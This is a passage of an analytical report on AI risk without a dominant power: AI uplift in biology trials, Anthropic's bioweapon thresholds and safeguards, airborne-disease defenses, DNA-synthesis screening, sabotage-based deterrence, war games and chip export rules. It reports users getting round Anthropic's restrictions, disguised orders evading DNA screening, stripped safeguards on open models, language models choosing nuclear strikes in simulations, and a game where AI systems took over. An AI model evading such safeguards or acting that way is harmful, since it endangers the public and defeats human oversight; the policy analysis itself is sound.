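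The evidence about timing applies to other dangers more readily than the evidence about damage. Glasswing's partners had from early April to the end of August to prepare for a capability that everyone in the field knew was coming. They were repairing software, which is far quicker to change than buildings or power grids, yet many open-source programs still had known vulnerabilities in November.

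## Biology: trials of AI help and evidence on defenses

Airborne diseases spread mostly inside buildings, which take much longer to change than software. Biology is the hardest case for a world without a common enforcer because the harm spreads by itself. A hacker has to break into each hospital separately, but patients and staff carry a virus from one hospital to the next. An attacker from the apocalyptic residual may need to succeed only once and does not fear punishment.

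Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, make a version of the weakest-front argument and suggest that an extremely deadly bioweapon could by itself defeat all other defenses. They rate biology as strongly favoring offense today, though they call their ratings speculative.

How dangerous biology is depends on how many people could make such a weapon and how far it would spread.

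### Novices with AI in a real laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but no help with the science.

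Three of the five tasks stood in for the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could search the internet but not use AI, and 77 to a group that could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who graded the work didn't know which group it came from.

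Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 percent compared with 55 percent), and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis, they pooled the five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range runs from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might have lowered the success rate somewhat or more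 than doubled it.

The models often suggested the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from a video than from written instructions.

The nine people who finished were still a long way from making a weapon. The researchers had supplied the laboratory and the materials, and some of the tasks were simpler than real ones. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and a better AI. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best public closed ones, so anyone can now download a model stronger than those in the trial and remove its safeguards.

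### Help on paper and help at the bench

AI has helped novices much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. That study had 57 participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which also lists two laboratory trials, with eight and ten people. One found no evidence that AI helped, and the other found a trend in AI's favor that was too weak to rely on.

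Studies of earlier models had found little help even with planning. In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The difference between the old and new results suggests that AI's help with planning has grown, although the studies used different tasks. A laboratory trial as large as the one in Boston, but with 2026 models, would show whether AI's help with lab work has grown too.

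Some of the newest evidence is weak. The developer Reflection compared plans that novices wrote using its new model, Beam, with plans written using an earlier Kimi model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But the trial can't rule out a danger, because the sample was small, one result was far from the others, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

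Beginners' lack of manual skill may also matter less in the future. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes AI systems that have planned and carried out physical experiments by themselves. A would-be attacker would still need access to an automated laboratory, whose owner could check what customers were doing.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds to classify its models' chemical and biological abilities. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. CB-1 therefore mainly concerns how many people could attack, while CB-2 concerns how bad the worst attack could be.

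Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic found that it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below CB-2.

In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on difficult scientific problems. One problem involved viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and analyzing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details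 mattered.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Mowshowitz also argues, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, that Anthropic weakened its policy by changing the definition of CB-2. The older definition covered any significant help to people developing new weapons, while the current one covers only models that can replace scarce experts. For Mythos 5, an earlier model, Anthropic called its judgment on CB-2 "much less clear" than before and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. That sounds close to the older definition, so the change could matter in practice.

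Outsiders can only partly check these judgments. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the public evidence depends heavily on tests that take a lot of human work. Such tests are hard to repeat for every new model.

Anthropic relies on safeguards to keep the dangerous abilities from most users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical organizations must apply to use Mythos. Safeguards have trouble telling harmful research from ordinary research. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* notes that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by studying a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

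Anthropic has already faced that problem with real users. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* counts five biology cases. The users were researchers with skills that the Boston novices lacked. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that they got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, but that Anthropic was not sure what they intended. Although Anthropic could close their accounts, it had no way to inspect their laboratories.

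### Could better defenses stop an epidemic?

If AI increases the number of people who can make a pathogen, safety depends more on how far the pathogen spreads. Epidemiologists measure this with the **reproduction number**, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when the number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The usual estimate for measles in a population without immunity is 12 to 18.

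Vitalik Buterin estimates that three kinds of defense could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. Cleaner air would reduce it fourfold. Tests that immediately told people they were infected, so they could quarantine, would reduce it threefold. A modest boost to the immune defenses of the nose and lungs would reduce it by a factor of 1.5. The combined reduction is 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. A disease's reproduction number would then fall from 15 to 15/18, or about 0.83, and the disease would die out.

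The margin is thin, since a disease that starts with a reproduction number of 18, the top of the range for measles, would be reduced to exactly 1. With only a tenfold cut, the bottom of Buterin's range, a disease that starts at 15 would still have a reproduction number of 1.5 and would keep growing. Even at 0.83, each person infected at the start leads to about five more cases before the chain of infection ends. An attack that infected 10,000 people directly would therefore cause about 60,000 cases in all, which would be terrible but far from ending civilization.

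Buterin's three factors are his own estimates, offered as an illustration. The evidence for them is uneven.

**Cleaner air (4).** The most encouraging result comes from a measles epidemic in 1941, when William Wells and colleagues compared classrooms near Philadelphia with and without ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air. About 54 percent of susceptible children caught measles in the classrooms without lamps and 13 percent in those with them. In a hospital in Lima in the 2000s, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. Ultraviolet lamps in the ward cut the share of animals infected from 35 percent to 9.5 percent.

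Ventilation has sometimes done as well. In a study of more than 10,000 Italian classrooms during the COVID-19 pandemic, those with the strongest mechanical ventilation had at least 80 percent fewer infections than those that relied on windows. But only about 300 of the classrooms had mechanical ventilation, and their schools may have differed in other ways. In the U.S. state of Georgia, elementary schools that improved both ventilation and filtration had 48 percent fewer cases.

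Trials in places where people live together have been less encouraging. An Australian randomized trial put air filters in the rooms of care home residents and found no statistically significant reduction in respiratory infections. Another tested ultraviolet lamps in the common areas of four homes. Infections fell by roughly a tenth in the main comparison, which could have been chance. Residents also share meals, staff and bathrooms, and a lamp in the lounge doesn't stop infections from spreading by those routes. So a fourfold reduction is plausible inside a well-equipped room but hasn't been shown for a whole society.

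**Immediate testing (3).** Slovakia tested most of its population with rapid tests in autumn 2020. In counties tested twice, the share of people testing positive fell by 58 percent in a week. The government also required infected people's households to quarantine and had closed many schools and restaurants, so testing accounts for only part of the drop. Infections soon rose again. Liverpool offered voluntary rapid tests to everyone in November 2020, and researchers estimated that this reduced hospital admissions by about 25 percent over two months.

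Buterin has in mind a better system that detects infection within hours without anyone having to take a test. Its success would still depend on how many people then isolated. In British surveys during the first year of the pandemic, only about 43 percent of people with COVID-19 symptoms said they had fully isolated. If 43 percent of infected people isolated perfectly and at once, and the rest changed nothing, spread would fall by a factor of about 1.75. A factor of 3 would require two-thirds to isolate, which they could do only if they could afford to miss work.

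**Stronger immune defenses (1.5).** This factor is the smallest and has the least support. One idea is to strengthen the immune response to infections in general. A large international trial tested this by giving health workers the BCG tuberculosis vaccine, which did not protect them from COVID-19. Other approaches may do better, but Buterin cites no measurement of a 1.5-fold reduction in transmission.

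These studies measured different things, so multiplying their results gives only a rough idea of the combined effect. If each case of a disease infects 15 people, the Philadelphia result for air (a factor of 4) and the Slovak result for testing (2.4) would together reduce that number to about 1.6. The Georgia and Liverpool results (1.9 and 1.3) would reduce it only to about 6. A disease that starts at 3, roughly the level of the original COVID-19 virus, would fall to 0.3 with the stronger results and 1.2 with the weaker ones. Existing technology could probably do a lot against a virus like that, but a virus that spread like measles would require much better technology.

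### Why half the protection gives much less than half the benefit

The eighteen-fold cut also assumes that everyone adopts all three measures. Suppose instead that each measure affects only half of the contacts through which the disease spreads. Clean air then lowers transmission to 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 62.5 percent of its former level. Doing the same calculation for the other two measures and multiplying the results gives about 35 percent.

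| Share of contacts that each measure covers | Total cut in transmission | Disease that starts at 15 | Disease that starts at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 5.2 | 1.04 |
| 80% | 7.3-fold | 2.1 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 1.4 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.83 | 0.17 |

For the disease with a starting reproduction number of 15, coverage has to reach about 97 percent before an epidemic shrinks. Schools near Philadelphia could put ultraviolet lamps in every classroom, but children also share buses, shops and homes. In a later trial of the lamps in New York State schools, measles fell little overall, apparently because children were also exposed outside the classroom.

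For the disease that starts at 3, half coverage nearly stops the spread. Whether a balance among many actors can rely on passive defense therefore depends heavily on which diseases an attacker can make.

In the table, uncovered contacts are spread evenly through the population. If they are concentrated in certain countries instead, the countries with full coverage are much safer. A traveler who brings in the disease still causes about five further cases on average, but the outbreak dies out. A country can thus protect itself without making its neighbors do the same.

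### How fast and at what cost

Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, including bioweapons. The COVID-19 pandemic showed how long such preparation takes when it begins after the outbreak.

Scientists in China published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine on December 2, almost eleven months later. That was by far the fastest a new vaccine had ever been developed. By the end of 2021, about half the world's people had received a full initial course, but fewer than one in ten in low-income countries had received even one dose. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by then.

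Governments and a group of vaccine funders hope to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of discovering a new threat, but even that could be too slow. In some cities, COVID-19 cases doubled every three days at first. If that rate continued, one case would become more than eight billion in 99 days. Growth would slow as people took precautions and the virus ran out of people to infect, but a vaccine would still arrive too late to be the first line of defense.

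Ventilation and air filtration in buildings improved slowly even when money was available. Congress gave American schools about $190 billion in pandemic aid, which they could spend on ventilation, among other things. Two years into the pandemic, a government survey found that 39 percent of public schools had replaced or upgraded their heating and ventilation systems, and 28 percent used portable high-grade air filters in classrooms. Opening windows was much more common. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that even the pandemic had not led to massive investment in defenses.

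A rich country could afford the equipment. American commercial buildings have about 97 billion square feet of floor space. Putting one $300 air cleaner in every 500 square feet would take 194 million machines and cost about $58 billion, before electricity and replacement filters. That is less than a third of the school aid. The estimate leaves out homes, where much infection happens. Manufacturers would need time to build that many machines, and poor countries would need help with the cost.

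England's testing and tracing program had a budget of £37 billion over two years, but a parliamentary committee found that it had failed in its main aim of breaking chains of transmission.

Masks are the fastest protection if governments have stockpiled them. A reusable respirator with replaceable filters costs roughly $30, and American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted one cuts the amount of airborne contaminants the wearer inhales to a tenth. Equipping 50 million essential workers would cost about $1.5 billion. These workers could keep food, water and power running while everyone else stayed home, which would allow time for vaccines.

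People can use that time only if they know that an attack has begun. Buterin wants machines that continuously sequence all the genetic material in air or sewage, because ordinary tests find only the viruses they were designed to detect. If cases double every three days, a warning one week earlier comes when the outbreak is only a fifth as large. The first country to find the virus can also warn all the others, so one rich government could provide this monitoring as a public good.

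### Screening orders for DNA

Policing can help before anyone has a pathogen to release. Most biologists who need a piece of DNA order it from a company, which builds it from the sequence they send. The company can compare the sequence with a database of dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and have an expert review anything suspicious. This screening affects few companies and doesn't intrude on anyone else's privacy.

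Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on common screening rules. It has grown to a few dozen members in North America, Europe and Asia, including China, and estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity. Nobody has a complete list of the suppliers outside it. Participation depends more on companies than on countries, because governments have mostly offered only guidance. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites a 2026 open letter calling for mandatory screening and recordkeeping.

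Even companies that screen can miss a dangerous order. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, sent disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. AI may improve such disguises. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the median human expert at tasks that included evading screening. AI can also help defenders. After Microsoft researchers found in 2023 that screening software missed some AI-designed versions of harmful proteins, the software's makers released an update that caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

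A supplier that doesn't screen does damage far out of proportion to its market share. Suppose there are 50 suppliers, and 49 of them catch 95 percent of dangerous orders. A customer who chose a supplier at random would get a dangerous order filled about 7 percent of the time. A customer who knew which supplier didn't screen would succeed every time, and better screening by the other 49 would make no difference. This is an extreme form of the holdout problem from the policing calculation, because a customer can switch to the supplier with the weakest screening more easily than a person can move to another country.

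Suppliers that screen DNA orders also need to warn each other about suspicious customers. If each supplier independently missed 5 percent of dangerous orders and none shared warnings, someone who tried ten of them would have about a 40 percent chance of getting an order through. If the first company to catch an order warned the rest and the police, that chance would fall to little more than 5 percent. Shared warnings and records may therefore reduce the risk more than a slightly better screening database would. Machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory leave another gap unless their manufacturers build screening into them.

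### Who could close the gap

Market pressure can close some of the gap in DNA screening. Universities, drug companies and research funders buy most synthetic DNA, and they could refuse to buy from suppliers that don't screen orders. The American government tried this in 2024 with a rule for research it funds. In May 2025, just after the rule was due to take effect, President Donald Trump ordered a revision. Pressure from buyers works on suppliers that want respectable customers, but it leaves a small market for suppliers willing to do without them. Screening also costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can undercut its rivals.

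A national law would remove that advantage within a country. A few countries are home to most of the large suppliers, so an agreement among the United States, China and the European Union would cover much of the industry. They could also require manufacturers to sell synthesis machines only to buyers who agree to screen. The Australia Group, through which about forty governments coordinate export controls, already covers some of these machines. China is not a member, and any agreement without it would leave a large gap.

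The remaining problem would be a country that had its own machines and let a supplier sell to anyone. Other governments could offer to pay for screening, cut off spare parts and chemicals, or ban their own laboratories from buying there. A hegemon could shut the supplier down. That would help if persuasion failed, but screening costs little and most governments have little reason to resist it, so a hegemon seems unnecessary for most of this work. The governments with the largest industries have not yet tried to make screening compulsory everywhere, so it is hard to argue that only force would succeed.

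Screening DNA orders can't stop a government that makes its own DNA for a weapons program. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably still have active offensive biological or chemical programs. Those states have expert staff and their own laboratories, so chatbot refusals and supplier screening wouldn't hinder them much.

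## Rival states: deterrence, war games and shared enforcement

Only other governments can restrain a state that makes its own weapons. The best-known plan for doing this without a dominant power comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They propose that rivals threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, and they call the resulting standoff **Mutual Assured AI Malfunction** (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

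### Deterrence by sabotage

Suppose a government learns that a rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival can control it, they may gain weapons that nobody can resist, such as a way to find every missile submarine. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. The government has a reason to disable the project before it succeeds in either case. Only the first danger is misuse, but it would be reason enough without the second.

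Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of possible attacks and want states to agree on its steps in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data center or its power plant, deleting code |
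| Physical attack | Striking a data center or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centers, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

If both sides expect such attacks, neither has much to gain from racing ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this is already the case, because large data centers are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also strike during construction.

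The paper calls its plan a "Multipolar Strategy" and explicitly rejects a bid for monopoly. A commission that advises Congress had recommended an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, but the paper predicts that China would attack such a project rather than wait to take orders from its owner. It also rejects a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the pause.

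MAIM can deter only people with something to lose, so the strategy also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Governments would license every sale of advanced chips and record where each chip went, and inspectors would check that it was still there. Companies would guard their models' weights and screen their users. The strategy therefore combines a balance of power among the strongest states with strict policing of everyone else.

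That combination requires states to cooperate against smugglers while they threaten each other's data centers. The superpowers managed something similar with nuclear weapons after 1968. A newer problem is that the plan relies on keeping the weights of dangerous models secret, but open-weight models are only months behind closed ones.

### What rivals would have to see

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, also thinks states won't accept a rival's bid for dominance. But in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis compares the plan with seven standard conditions for deterrence and finds it weak on most of them. Three of the conditions are that a rival can't reach its goal without crossing a forbidden line, that others can tell when it does, and that everyone knows where the line is.

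Satellites can find a data center, but they can't show what its chips are computing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model. R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had let the company build it with much less computing power than American developers were using. A spy agency that only counted chips could miss such an advance. If the agency spies harder, the rival may take it for theft, because the secrets that reveal the rival's progress also help the agency's own country catch up.

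False alarms could start a conflict. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and the United States mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence. Suppose a government watches five harmless projects and has a 1 percent chance each year of misreading each one. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent. A false alarm is tolerable if the government responds by sabotaging a training run, but may not be if it responds with a missile strike.

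Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat. It could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but that would look much like blackmail.

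Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at fully automated AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade of research would fit into a year. MIRI objects that this line comes so late that rivals would have almost no time to react, and that a country could approach it in small steps. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so there may never be a moment when an attack is clearly justified. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast this gradual change with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable.

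Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, and they argue that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. But everybody notices when a cyberattack causes a blackout, while automated research can go on without anyone outside the company noticing.

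### Whether sabotage would stop anyone

A threat to make a project fail is credible only if the attacker can carry it out. Developers monitor training closely, and after an attack they can restore a saved copy of the model. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher who had criticized MAIM earlier, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

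The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter a government, because giving up the project means losing it anyway. Suppose the government values dominance at twenty times the project's cost. If it cares only about the average outcome, it will keep trying unless sabotage succeeds more than 95 percent of the time. Leaders who dislike risk might give up at a lower success rate, as Abecassis acknowledges, but leaders who fear that a rival will achieve dominance first might not.

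Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even against a government that won't stop. Such a government has to spend money on protection, it may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, and if it fortifies everything, others learn what it intends. This claim is more modest than the original one, that no power would dare to try. Still, a delay in its progress could greatly help countries trying to improve their defenses against pathogens or hackers.

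The target might also hit back. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to that. As cybersecurity improves, the milder threats may stop working, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would then depend entirely on missiles, which it calls dangerously unstable. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.)

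*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why nuclear deterrence is steadier. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. A first strike pays only if the gain is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If I is 10, D is 1,000 and the strike has an even chance of success, the gain has to exceed 1,020. If submarines reduce that chance to 10 percent, the gain has to exceed 9,100. The paper assumes that whoever wins the race to AGI dominates everyone else completely, so the loser can't retaliate and nothing similar deters the leader.

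Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD. It relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, and it can work even if nobody knows who the saboteur was. But it leaves no second chance if the saboteurs act too late, so detecting the project in time matters more.

The loser of an AI race may not be helpless. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make a nuclear first strike safe or provide a perfect missile defense. Nobody could test such a system realistically, and the other side could use decoys, move its weapons around, or disconnect them from networks. If so, a nuclear power that fell behind in AI would still be very dangerous to invade.

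If Fearon is right, nuclear states have less reason to fear a rival's AI, and less need for a hegemon or a sabotage pact. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken belief that a rival is about to gain a safe first strike could still cause a war. Fearon worries more that AI will put weapons of mass destruction in the hands of small groups, against which nuclear missiles are no help.

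### War games with human players

No two governments have fought over superintelligence, so researchers have people act out the crisis. Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the AI race, usually has four teams representing technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. The teams choose policies, and a moderator works out the consequences.

The game's developers reviewed 43 sessions in 2024. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), they found that companies generally raced, and often neglected safety internally while promising it to governments. In some games, governments that thought they were falling behind used military force to keep the leader from releasing a transformative AI. This is the preemption that MAIM's supporters predict.

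TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this made China more likely to invade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

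In the games that Abecassis saw, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects. Spying, hacking and missile strikes slowed both countries down but never stopped development altogether. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gets a similar result from a one-round mathematical game. Both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but each gains by sabotaging the other, so both do it. MAIM is meant to work usually through the threat of sabotage alone, but these results suggest that low-level sabotage would be normal and the race would continue more slowly.

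Two war games run by the group behind the AI 2027 scenario ended in opposite ways. In one, a competent American government that was very worried about AI proposed a joint pause. China accepted because it would probably have lost the race otherwise, and humans stayed in control. In the other, the worried and competent government was China's. It had less computing power and fewer allies, and it could not persuade the United States to stop or even win over partners such as Brazil. Missile strikes destroyed many data centers, but AI systems still took over. That game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act, though one participant thought China could have played more aggressively.

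In RAND's exercises, participants play American officials advising the president on an AI crisis, so a session ends with a recommendation instead of a war or a treaty. Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per session. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in the "Two Moonshots" scenario, players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would have a lasting advantage gave more aggressive advice. It also reports that in a scenario about a global cyberattack by AI agents, players chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself.

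These games are weak evidence about what governments would do. The players risk nothing, and people who volunteer for a game about superintelligence probably take superintelligence more seriously than the average minister does. The organizers also decide how close superintelligence is and how well sabotage works, and these choices may determine the result. We can't estimate how likely a preemptive attack is from a few dozen games with different rules. Girven says that RAND's goal is preparedness, not prediction.

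War games are better at revealing what officials would need to know. RAND's players could not agree on a response without knowing who had attacked, and a real government would have the same problem. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, recommends an exercise that bears directly on MAIM, testing when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI (CNAS, 2026).

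### Simulations with language models

Language models can play such games much more cheaply. In *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation*, DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L (2026) had four models play the companies that built them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Each turn represented a year, in which the companies competed for chips, money and influence. The models cooperated more when they communicated more. But the rules required them to tell the truth about their actions, and rival states can't count on that from each other. The runs were also short, and DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L suggest trying 10 to 50 turns, with lying allowed.

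In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London simulated nuclear crises, with a much darker result. He had three commercial models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of them. The other study was about business competition with honest players rather than armed confrontation, so the two results don't contradict each other. The difference suggests that the setting has a large influence on what the models do.

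A model is also trained on a great deal of fiction and strategic theory about nuclear war, and may be repeating what characters in such stories do. Unlike a president, it has no country to lose. A thousand runs would give a precise estimate of how that model plays, but would not be better evidence of how a president would act. The results matter more directly if governments start using such models for advice in a crisis.

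### Sharing the enforcement

Instead of a hegemon, Kokotajlo would prefer that the major powers govern advanced AI jointly, roughly as the UN Security Council is supposed to govern threats to peace. The best-known published plan for this, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice* summarizes the scenario's proposal, Plan A, as an arms control deal under which the two countries regulate the most advanced AI together, so that neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners.

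*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit how much computing anyone could use to train a model. The coalition would check compliance by tracking chips, so its members wouldn't need to trust each other much.

The coalition could also punish countries by withholding chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. American firms design most of the chips. If Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States agreed, they could cut off almost any other country's supply without using force. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and that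 countries without a certificate be barred from importing advanced chips.

A group could try to avoid the rule by linking many ordinary computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run spread across several locations reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of the leading models, and even that used advanced chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model this way would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organize in secret.

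Some experts doubt that states can agree on limits for AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control suits AI poorly, because civilian and military systems are often identical and inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. Companies would join to keep their access to government contracts and foreign markets. This separation could make rival states less nervous, but it would do little against a terrorist who uses a civilian model.

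### What the American chip rules show

For years the United States has, on its own authority, restrained a rival by restricting exports of the best chips to China. Chinese companies got around this by renting the same chips in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

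*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. The company's forecast assumes a complete cutoff, and the rule is only about two weeks old, so its real effect is still unknown.

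A slowdown of that size would give defenders more time. Suppose each Moonshot model were three months behind the best closed models when it was released. With a new release every six months, Moonshot's newest model would be about six months behind on average. With one release a year, it would be about nine months behind. Defenders would gain three months, unless another developer of open models filled the gap.

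The rule is closer to hegemony than to a coalition, because one country wrote it and applies it to data centers elsewhere. It also targets China, while every plan for a coalition needs China as a member. Beijing could see the rule as a reason to negotiate, or as proof that it needs to make all its own chips. CNAS recommends denying American technology to China's AI developers while opening diplomatic channels with China about AI, and expects constant tension between rivalry and coordination. Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement between the United States and China.

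### Where enforcement could fail

A coalition modeled on the Security Council would inherit its veto, so it could punish small countries but not its own strongest members. Careful drafting can help a little. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so no single country's veto could protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China refused to recognize them. An automatic ban on chip exports would be stronger because it would work as long as the few countries that make the chips applied it.

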